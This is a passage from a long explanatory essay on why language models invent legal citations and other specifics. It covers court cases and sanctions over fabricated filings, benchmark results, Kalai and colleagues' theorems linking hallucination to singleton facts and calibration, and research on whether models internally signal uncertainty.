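The fake opinion also contains misgrounded citations. It cites *In re Rimstat*, with the right name and numbers, on a point about bankruptcy, but the real decision is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) examined automatic lookup of citations in a network built from real court decisions. When the network's coverage was high enough, most of the citations the check flagged were fabricated, but it missed many other fabrications, so the share of citations that fail the check is not a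 hallucination rate.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often this happens. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The earlier figures below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), Charlotin's page, and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and downloaded the whole database in October.

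| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 690 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 2026 | 2,334 |

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. An entry may contain ten fabricated citations or none, since a false quotation from a real case is enough. According to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), fabricated citations were the most common type of hallucination through mid-December 2025, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

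An entry also does not imply a punishment, and many record only a warning. Vaquill counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, of which the database marked 116 as having led to a professional sanction.

The total is a minimum. If a case settles before anyone checks the brief, or a judge ignores an untraceable citation without comment, there is no decision for Charlotin to find. Coverage is also better for the United States, where court documents are easier to get. Of the 2,184 October entries, 1,492 were American. Still, Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Nobody can turn the total into a rate without knowing how many filings people now write with AI.

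### Why the count rose, and whether it is now falling

The number of recorded cases is a product of three quantities, and the database measures none of them separately:

$$\text{recorded cases} = \text{filings written with AI} \times \text{share with an uncorrected error} \times \text{share of those a court writes about}$$

Suppose AI-assisted filings tripled, the share with an uncorrected error halved, and courts noticed the same proportion of those errors as before. The number of known cases would rise by half even though the tools had become twice as reliable.

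Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which the share of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) using AI at work rose from 80 percent in 2025 to 96 percent in 2026.

The effect of better detection is harder to judge. eDiscovery Today doubted that it explained the growth, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database contains only court decisions. If nobody noticed a fake citation in 2023, no court wrote about it, and better detection today won't find it unless someone rereads the old brief.

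In 2026 the quarterly number of cases began to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools.

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds older cases to the database. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. If the quarters go by date of decision, he must have added about 250 pre-2026 cases since then, and probably only a minority of those date from the last two weeks of December. He will presumably find more from 2026 too. Another 86 cases would bring the third quarter level with the first, so the decline is plausible but not yet certain. Vaquill's annual count of cases involving American lawyers also shows no decline, with 207 for all of 2025 and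 361 for 2026 by October 12.

### Who files them

Most of these filings come from people without a lawyer. The oldest entry that eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases a Compiled List* (2025) found in the database is a ruling from eight days before *Mata*, about a brief written without a lawyer in a dispute with the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* reported that the American entries in October 2025 included 160 from self-represented litigants and 114 from lawyers and paralegals. A year later Vaquill counted 885 and 587. The total had grown fivefold, while the self-represented share rose only from 58 to 60 percent.

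In Canada, the share filed by self-represented litigants is higher. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published decisions from January 2024 to March 10, 2026 and found 111 in which a court or tribunal flagged citations to nonexistent cases. Self-represented litigants had filed the citations in 87 of them, or 78 percent. Of the 111 decisions, seven were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026.

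The 111 decisions involved at least 211 nonexistent cases. The real number is probably higher, because in 54 of the decisions the court didn't identify the fake citations. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in only 82 decisions, so the rest could include some human errors. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the count is based on public decisions that anyone can look up.

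Someone who can't afford a lawyer often can't afford a legal database either, and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Nothing in a confident, correctly formatted list of citations shows that a case is invented. Macintosh Zheng points out that such a person will sign in good faith a statement that the citations are authentic.

Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers behind the 114 American cases. They came from 129 firms and offices, counting each firm separately where several were involved:

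| Size | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 100 | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 | 7 | 5% |
| Government offices | 2 | 2% |

The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56 percent of the cases and defendants in 31 percent. Five lawyers appeared more than once, and one of them was called out in four cases within 30 days.

The table can't show that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for most of the cases even if every lawyer ran the same risk. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files. Small firms do have fewer people to check a brief, and the firm in *Mata* had no subscription to Westlaw or LexisNexis.

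The records are even less informative about which tools invented the citations. A tool was named in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. ChatGPT was named in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI products in six and Claude in five. ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot, so its lead is weak evidence that it invents more cases than its competitors.

### Three filings from 2026

Large firms make these mistakes too. On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing lawyers told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist (Legal Cheek, 2026). Nine days after filing, the firm apologized to the judge in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). According to Law360's *Sullivan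 & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), the firm attached a list of the errors and said it had rechecked its other filings in the matter and found no more errors that it attributed to AI.

*New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a brief filed by Stephen Aarons, a defense lawyer. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials and expected "a bulletproof summary." The brief he filed included police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist, which is worse than a false citation. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board.

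Schwartz had asked about law that ChatGPT may never have learned, but Aarons supplied the record himself, so a lack of training text about the trial doesn't explain the invented witnesses. Errors in the computer-generated transcript might explain some of them, but the report doesn't discuss this. Aarons's client now has a new lawyer, and the appeal is still pending.

In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The *Guardian* understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search, so a rule against using chatbots for research might not have prevented the error. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory," according to the *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). By then, a British tracker run by a barrister had recorded 100 suspected or confirmed cases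 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### What the courts impose

Most financial penalties for lawyers are small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the American lawyer entries, including orders to pay the other side's legal costs, and the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Someone had deleted the fake cases from a brief but left in the statements of law that rested on them, which the court called a coverup.

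Judges often punish lawyers more for their response to a mistake than for the mistake itself, as Castel had. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with hallucinated citations and for evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). The court said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Another appeals court made a similar remark in *Lnu v. Blanche*, where it suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months.

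Courts usually give lighter penalties to people without lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found no large fines against them in New York. Many of the self-represented litigants in Charlotin's entries for December 2025 received only a warning. But that same month, a California appeals court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $64,235 in fines and costs.

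### How often the models themselves get it wrong

Court decisions show only the errors that the person filing missed and someone else caught. To measure how often a model makes such errors, researchers have to question it directly. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) were the first to do this systematically, in *Large Legal Fictions*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all now long out of date, on randomly selected cases from the federal trial courts, the appeals courts and the Supreme Court.

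The easiest of the 14 tasks were to state whether a case existed, which court decided it, what its citation was and who wrote the majority opinion. Harder ones were to state whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, or to provide a quotation. The hardest were to determine whether two cases agreed, or to identify the central legal question.

When asked about randomly chosen court cases, GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 did so 88 percent of the time. Most of those cases are obscure, while a brief relies on well-known ones, so the 58 percent figure can't be read as the share of fake citations in a brief written with GPT-4.

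The models made fewer errors on prominent cases and on cases from courts with national influence, and they were weak on local law. They also did better on newer cases, but *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), which summarizes the results, reports that they performed best on cases some years behind current doctrine.

This would be expected if the models hadn't seen enough text about obscure cases, so it gives some support to the view that more training would help. But ignorance alone doesn't explain a false answer, because a model could also say that it doesn't know the case. The four models' confidence scores matched their accuracy poorly unless the researchers adjusted the scores afterward. The models also often accepted legal mistakes in the questions they were given. For instance, a model might give a plausible explanation of why a judge dissented from a decision that the judge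 had actually joined. Schwartz unintentionally made a similar mistake in his prompt when he asked for "specific holdings" on a point no court had decided.

Results from tests on newer models vary widely with the task. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gave 92 legal drafting assignments to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of hallucinated citations did not fall steadily from one generation to the next. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did significantly worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

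One reason may be that the newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones. Citing more cases makes a false citation more likely even if the error rate stays the same. If 4 percent of citations are false, independently of one another, a brief with five citations has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one false citation. With 20 citations, the chance is 56 percent.

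*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying or correcting citations from American court opinions without looking anything up. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave misleading answers more than 94 percent of the time. Larger models and models with extra legal training did only slightly better, which suggests that scale is not a quick remedy. The 94 percent figure overstates how often models invent citations, because it also counts answers that overlap too little with the authorities in the original opinion, so a real and relevant case could presumably count as misleading.

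The best results are for statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law in November 2026 and found that the best ones almost never invented a citation, even from memory. Weaker models still did so often. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9 percent of its citations, and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1 percent. Eighty-two percent of all the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law. When the models could search, all 13 proprietary ones invented almost no citations or none at all.

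A country has far fewer statutes than court decisions, and lawyers cite the important statutes constantly, so a model has many more chances to learn them. Success with Thai statutes therefore doesn't show that the same models could cite an obscure American appeal from memory. We can't tell from the two American tests either, because they came out in May and June 2026 and don't cover the models released since.

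## Why does a model trained on so much text still invent specifics?

Gaps in the training text explain why a model lacks some facts, but not why it makes up replacements. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth," Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy." All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know.

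The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, gave a mathematical explanation in *Nature* in May 2026. They proved that a model that predicts text well will still produce errors of this sort, even if every sentence in its training text is true. (They blame the scoring of tests for the survival of these errors after post-training, which is a separate argument.)

### From writing answers to judging them

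Kalai and colleagues start with judging whether a finished statement is valid, which is easier than writing one. The statements might, for example, all give people's birthdays in the same format. Half are true and come from the training text, and the other half are drawn at random from all the plausible false ones.

Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, because it assigns a probability to every text. Anything with a probability above a chosen cutoff is labeled valid. Kalai and colleagues set the cutoff at 1 divided by the number of possible false statements.

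If a false statement has a probability above the cutoff, the model labels it valid and will also write it with at least that probability.

Suppose some true statements fall below the cutoff, so the model labels them invalid. If the model is calibrated, texts below the cutoff make up the same share of its output as they do of real text. True statements can't account for much of that share, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so the rest must be false statements.

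Together, these two cases imply that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging. The factor of two comes from the makeup of the pile. A model that can't tell true from false mislabels half of the pile, but nearly everything it writes is false, because false statements far outnumber true ones.

### The theorem, term by term

Theorem 1 makes this exact:

$$err \;\ge\; 2\,err_{iiv} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

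- *err* is the probability that the model writes an error.
- *err<sub>iiv</sub>* is the share of the pile that the model mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*| is the number of valid texts and |*E*| the number of plausible errors.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. Let *T* be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff, 1/|*E*|. Then *δ* is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in *T* and the share of the training text that does.

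If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and we ignore abstention, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. That label is correct for all the wrong dates but not for the right one, so *err<sub>iiv</sub>* is one half. No text lies above the cutoff, so *δ* is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7 percent.

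Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. Suppose the texts above the cutoff make up 70 percent of the training text but only 60 percent of the model's output. Raising their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining adjusts the model to make such improvements. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

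Poor calibration is one leading explanation for hallucination, but the theorem shows that even a calibrated model must err. The fault can still lie in a mismatch between confidence and knowledge, because the theorem concerns the probabilities behind the text, and readers see only the text. In the birthday example, the model is perfectly calibrated because it gives every date the same small probability. The mismatch arises when it writes a sentence that states one date without indicating that the other 364 were just as likely.

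### Counting the facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be asked a question whose answer was not in its training data, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Two hundred of these mentions concern people whose birthdays appear only once, and the other 800 concern 100 famous people. The singleton rate is the share of mentions, not people, that appear only once, so here it is 200/1,000, or 20 percent. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20 percent chance that it was the only one for that person and that the remaining 999 don't contain the date. The next mention anyone writes is much like the one we removed, so there is about a 20 percent chance that it concerns someone whose birthday is missing from the training text.

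A calibrated model writes about such people as often as real text does. It has no pattern to go on and 365 dates to choose from, so it will be wrong in about 20% × 364/365 of its answers, or 19.9 percent. The formal version, Theorem 3, holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

$$err \;\ge\; sr \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

*sr* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples and |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. The formula uses |*E<sub>c</sub>*| for the question with the fewest wrong answers. It includes a 2 because each question has two valid answers, the right one and "I don't know."

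The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, uses the fact that a model's output can't depend on an answer that was absent from its training data. The right answer, such as a date, can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training ended, so no model can do better than chance at identifying it.

Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, are used to estimate how much is missing from it. They aren't necessarily the facts a model gets wrong. The supplement describes a calibrated model that perfectly remembers everything it has read even once. It still errs at about the singleton rate, because the people it gets wrong are ones it has never read about. This example also shows that nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate.

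More text fills some of these gaps but also adds new rare facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the singleton result, Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Their example is a post about what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear once, a calibrated model will invent about half the lunches it describes.

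### A rare dose and an obscure appeal

Legal citations fit the singleton result well. Nothing about the parties to an appeal predicts the volume and page where the decision appears, and the Federal Reporter's third series has roughly a million combinations, so the term 2/|*E<sub>c</sub>*| is negligible. A model that has never read the citation can get the format right but is very unlikely to guess the volume and page.

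Drug doses fit the theorem less well because they are not entirely arbitrary. A model that was never trained on the pediatric dose of a rare drug may have learned the adult dose and the doses of similar drugs. Suppose this leaves ten plausible round figures, nine of them wrong. Then 2/|*E<sub>c</sub>*| is 2/9, or 22 percent. Subtracting that from a singleton rate of 20 percent gives a negative number, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate. A model that guessed evenly among the ten figures would still be wrong 90 percent of the time.

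The term with *N* is also a problem, because it is 33 percentage points with 100,000 training examples and falls to half a point only with about a billion, which few narrow medical topics can have. Turing's estimate is accurate even for small collections when averaged over possible collections, so a 20 percent singleton rate is still a sensible warning about pediatric doses, though not a proven minimum.

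The 20 percent figure also depends on people asking about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Pharmacists know the common doses and look up the rare ones, so a model would probably do worse on their questions.

Both examples combine patterns, which a model can learn from other cases, with details that it has to have read:

| | Pattern | Arbitrary detail |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday | A month and a day | Which day |
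| Drug dose | Milligrams per kilogram, multiplied by weight | 15 mg/kg for intravenous acetaminophen in a child of 2 to 12 |
| Court citation | Name, volume, reporter, page, court, year | *J.D. v. Azar* starts at page 1291 of volume 925 |

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to err on facts that follow entirely from a rule, such as 572 < 120,523. Errors are easy to miss in facts that combine a pattern with a specific detail, because a model can learn the pattern perfectly without knowing the detail, then present an invented detail in the correct format.

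The theorem does not cover the invented case *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Kalai and colleagues assume that prompts resemble the training text and have a right answer, but Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for holdings that no court had issued. Kalai and Vempala compare such requests to the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named," which has no factual completion, and they expect models to hallucinate more in these cases.

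### Why models invent references to well-known works

The singleton result doesn't explain why models so often invent references, as Kalai and colleagues point out themselves. An article's title tends to appear on its author's web page and CV, on a publication server and in other articles' reference lists. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, and the theorem then permits a low error rate. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Leading court decisions raise the same puzzle, since later opinions cite them repeatedly.

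Kalai and Vempala argue that neural networks are poorly suited to storing exact records. A database stores each article title as a separate entry and returns either the entry or nothing, whereas a model has to encode titles in the same parameters as grammar, chemistry and everything else it has learned. They note that this can exhaust the model's capacity even when it has far more parameters than there are articles.

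Theorem 1 also applies when no setting of a model's parameters would let it separate valid texts from errors. The model's labeling error then has a minimum above zero, and its writing error has a minimum about twice as high. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of," such a model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It can't distinguish the sentence that should continue with "her mind" from the one that should continue with "his mind," so it will be wrong at least half the time across the two, no matter how much text it was trained on.

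The half-correct *Zicherman* citation in the fake *Varghese* opinion looks like the same failure. A model that compresses its training text might return half a record, which a database wouldn't do.

For references, this explanation is still a conjecture. Kalai and colleagues write only that poor representations "could be to blame," and did not measure how much of the problem comes from storage. Some later theory also points to limited capacity. According to the survey in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), analyses of compression explain why a model with limited capacity can favor frequent knowledge over rare facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats the problem as telling facts from nonfacts with limited memory, and concludes that confident errors can result from the best possible use of that memory.

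Kalai and Vempala argue that it makes sense for a model to consult a database of facts while it writes, even if the database contains only the model's training text. This remedy follows if storage is the problem, though the singleton result alone wouldn't suggest it.

### How well the assumptions hold

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text, which no real model has. This doesn't weaken their conclusion, because they are proving a minimum error rate and expect flawed text to add errors. Their assumption that each fact can be written in only one way doesn't weaken it either.

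The random false statements in the pile matter more, because somebody has to decide which errors count as plausible. A careless list of errors weakens the bound but never makes it false. Suppose we add 364 absurd dates, such as the 40th of March, to the birthday example. The model easily recognizes them as false, so its labeling error falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the theorem now guarantees only that its error rate is at least about 50 percent. The model hasn't changed and is still wrong 99.7 percent of the time.

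Kalai and Vempala assumed that unseen facts follow no pattern, so that every statement missing from the training text is, on average, equally likely to be true. This is the assumption most open to challenge. According to *Innovation* (2026), one version of their bound doesn't need the full assumption, but that version becomes useless once there is enough training text.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that in science some unseen statements are far more plausible than others. They trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences while controlling the singleton rate. Models trained on more singletons correctly predicted more results from after their training. In their theory, a model whose candidate statements have an even chance of being true will make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination.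 Rare facts therefore lead to some correct guesses as well as false ones. The same is presumably true of doses for closely related drugs, but page numbers can't be guessed this way.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the main experimental test. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 records of films with their actors, directors and years. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. This smaller rise is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration rose as well.

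They then trained four language models on invented biographies and deliberately worsened their calibration by repeating some examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40 percent. But in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. All four models are tiny by current standards. The journal lists the reviewers as Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the test supports.

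### Why a finished product can escape

Theorem 1 holds for every language model, including the ones people use, but it is informative only when *δ* is small, and post-training can make *δ* large.

A model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" makes no errors. Its training text contains dates and its output contains only abstentions, so *δ* is 1 and the theorem's minimum error rate falls below zero. A useful assistant, which would abstain only on the questions it can't answer, would also avoid the minimum, because it would say "I don't know" more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this technical sense. The percentages it states when a user asks how sure it is could still be perfectly calibrated.

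Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough, because the singleton theorem holds however many the text contains. A pretrained model learns how often writers say they don't know something, but the gaps in their knowledge differ from the model's. Someone writing an obituary knows the birthday and states it, so a model that imitates obituaries will state one too, even when it doesn't know the right date.

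### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, do draw that conclusion, from a very different argument. They define hallucination as any departure from a "ground truth" function that gives the one correct output for every input. Then they list all possible models, ask each of them every question, and construct a truth that contradicts them:

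| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **A** | B | A |
| Model 2 | B | **B** | A |
| Model 3 | A | A | **A** |
| Constructed truth | B | A | B |

The correct answer to question 1 is defined to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on through the list of models. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. The argument works for any design and any amount of training data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats it and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional."

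The proof is sound but has little to do with doses or court cases. It shows that there is *some* truth every model would get wrong, but it constructs that truth to contradict a list of computer programs, which is not how the dose of acetaminophen was chosen. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for errors on problems a model can compute, and looking up a dose is surely one of those. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to models that use outside sources of knowledge.

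Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, add that a model can have infinitely many possible errors and still rarely make one. A model that failed on every question longer than a million characters would fail on infinitely many questions, but almost no user would notice. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes. They argue that when hallucinations are common in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

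That reply to Xu and colleagues is right, but it offers limited comfort because nobody can collect enough data about a birthday that no document records. Kalai and Vempala draw the training text and the real world from the same distribution, so Suzuki and colleagues are wrong to set their work aside as a case where the two differ. The errors arise because any collection of text is finite.

OpenAI's preprint of the *Nature* article gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. It would make a poor assistant, so the difficulty is avoiding false answers while remaining useful.

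### Other causes

Some hallucinations repeat mistakes in the training text, and others repeat statements that were once true. Courts and textbooks treated *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as good law for decades, so a model may have read the old rule far more often than it read that the Supreme Court had overturned the case. The same can happen when a new guideline changes a dose. Repetition in the training text makes a model less likely to invent a fact, but it also makes a fact harder to replace once it is outdated.

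Models also make errors because they receive text as tokens, which are often pieces of words rather than single letters. "DEEPSEEK," for example, might be split into D, EEP, SEE and K. When OpenAI's researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Many models also split long numbers, so the page number 1339 might arrive as 13 and 39. This could plausibly contribute to garbled citations and doses, but the letter-counting test doesn't establish that it does.

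Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one token at a time doesn't by itself create the statistical problem, because any way of assigning probabilities to whole documents can also be expressed one token at a time. People often blame this procedure for invented specifics, on the grounds that a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" must then produce a date. Kalai and Vempala allow that the procedure may still matter in practice, because a model with limited computing power can start a sentence that it has no true way to finish.

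## Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A model that starts a sentence it can't truthfully finish may still have some internal sign that the next word is a guess. When researchers say that models lack calibration, they can mean that no such sign exists, or that it exists but the answer doesn't express it. In the first case, the model would have to learn something new before it could warn anyone, while in the second it already has the information and the problem is getting it into the answer.

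Most of the evidence supports the second view, but the internal signal is cruder than "I don't know this fact."

### Early tests of self-assessment

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They asked a model a question, then showed it the question with its own answer and asked whether that answer was true or false. They took the probability the model assigned to "true" as its confidence. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when this probability was above 50 percent than they were overall. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, however, unless the prompt included solved examples.

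The researchers also trained the model to predict from the question alone how likely it was to answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question, and if 20 were right, the correct prediction was two-thirds. On new trivia questions, the predictions separated those the model could usually answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without further training, its predictions scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming, 0.62 on math word problems and 0.61 on completing stories.

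A model that predicts whether it will answer correctly might only be recognizing hard questions. An obscure bankruptcy appeal is hard for every model, so a low predicted chance of success needn't reflect anything specific to the model making the prediction. Kadavath and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was slightly better at predicting its own results than the other's.

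### Before and after post-training

GPT-4's calibration got worse during post-training, according to measurements OpenAI published in 2023. Few developers have published such measurements since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

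Outsiders can make the comparison only when a developer releases both the pretrained and the post-trained version. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this for six open models from 2024 and 2025, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table gives their calibration errors:

| Model | Token probability, before | Token probability, after | Stated percentage, before | Stated percentage, after |
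|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Post-training made both measures worse for every model, even though it raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average.

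The stated percentages look so bad partly because the researchers asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options separately, including the three wrong ones. The stated percentages can therefore add up to more than 100 percent, unlike the token probabilities of the four options. A model that gave 95 percent for every option would have a calibration error of 0.70, because only a quarter of the options are right. Several of the post-trained models came close to that figure, so their stated confidence would be of little use to a doctor checking an answer.

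The same researchers also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed the same answer in either the model's earlier reply or the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's reply, depending on how they measured confidence. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

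Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why some further training damages calibration. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the ones with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, and size made little difference. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The one trained further on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one then trained on preferences between answers did not.

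Pretraining and training on example answers both tend to correct probabilities that are too high or too low. Preference training rewards the preferred answer and does not correct probabilities in a comparable way.

Pretraining can correct a model's confidence in a whole answer only if the model has some estimate of its likely answers before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict a model's answers from the question alone. Models were better calibrated when the add-on could learn to do this easily. Learning was harder when models had to write out their reasoning on math problems, and in that setting even pretrained models were poorly calibrated. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was usually right even when it was only a modest share of the 50 sampled answers. Many current models reason in writing before they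 answer, so good calibration in a pretrained model may not carry over to the finished product.

Post-training doesn't necessarily destroy the signal in a model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that one of their models looked badly miscalibrated after training on human preferences, but that flattening its probabilities by the same amount on three tests largely corrected this. Post-training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that this adjustment can't repair.

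### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes identifying features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts) in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, and tracing how these features affect one another.

A group of features that is active by default leads the model to reply that it can't answer. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, "known answer" features, which are associated with familiar names, suppress this group, and the model answers "basketball." For Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognize, nothing suppresses the group, so the model declines to answer. When researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence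 than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

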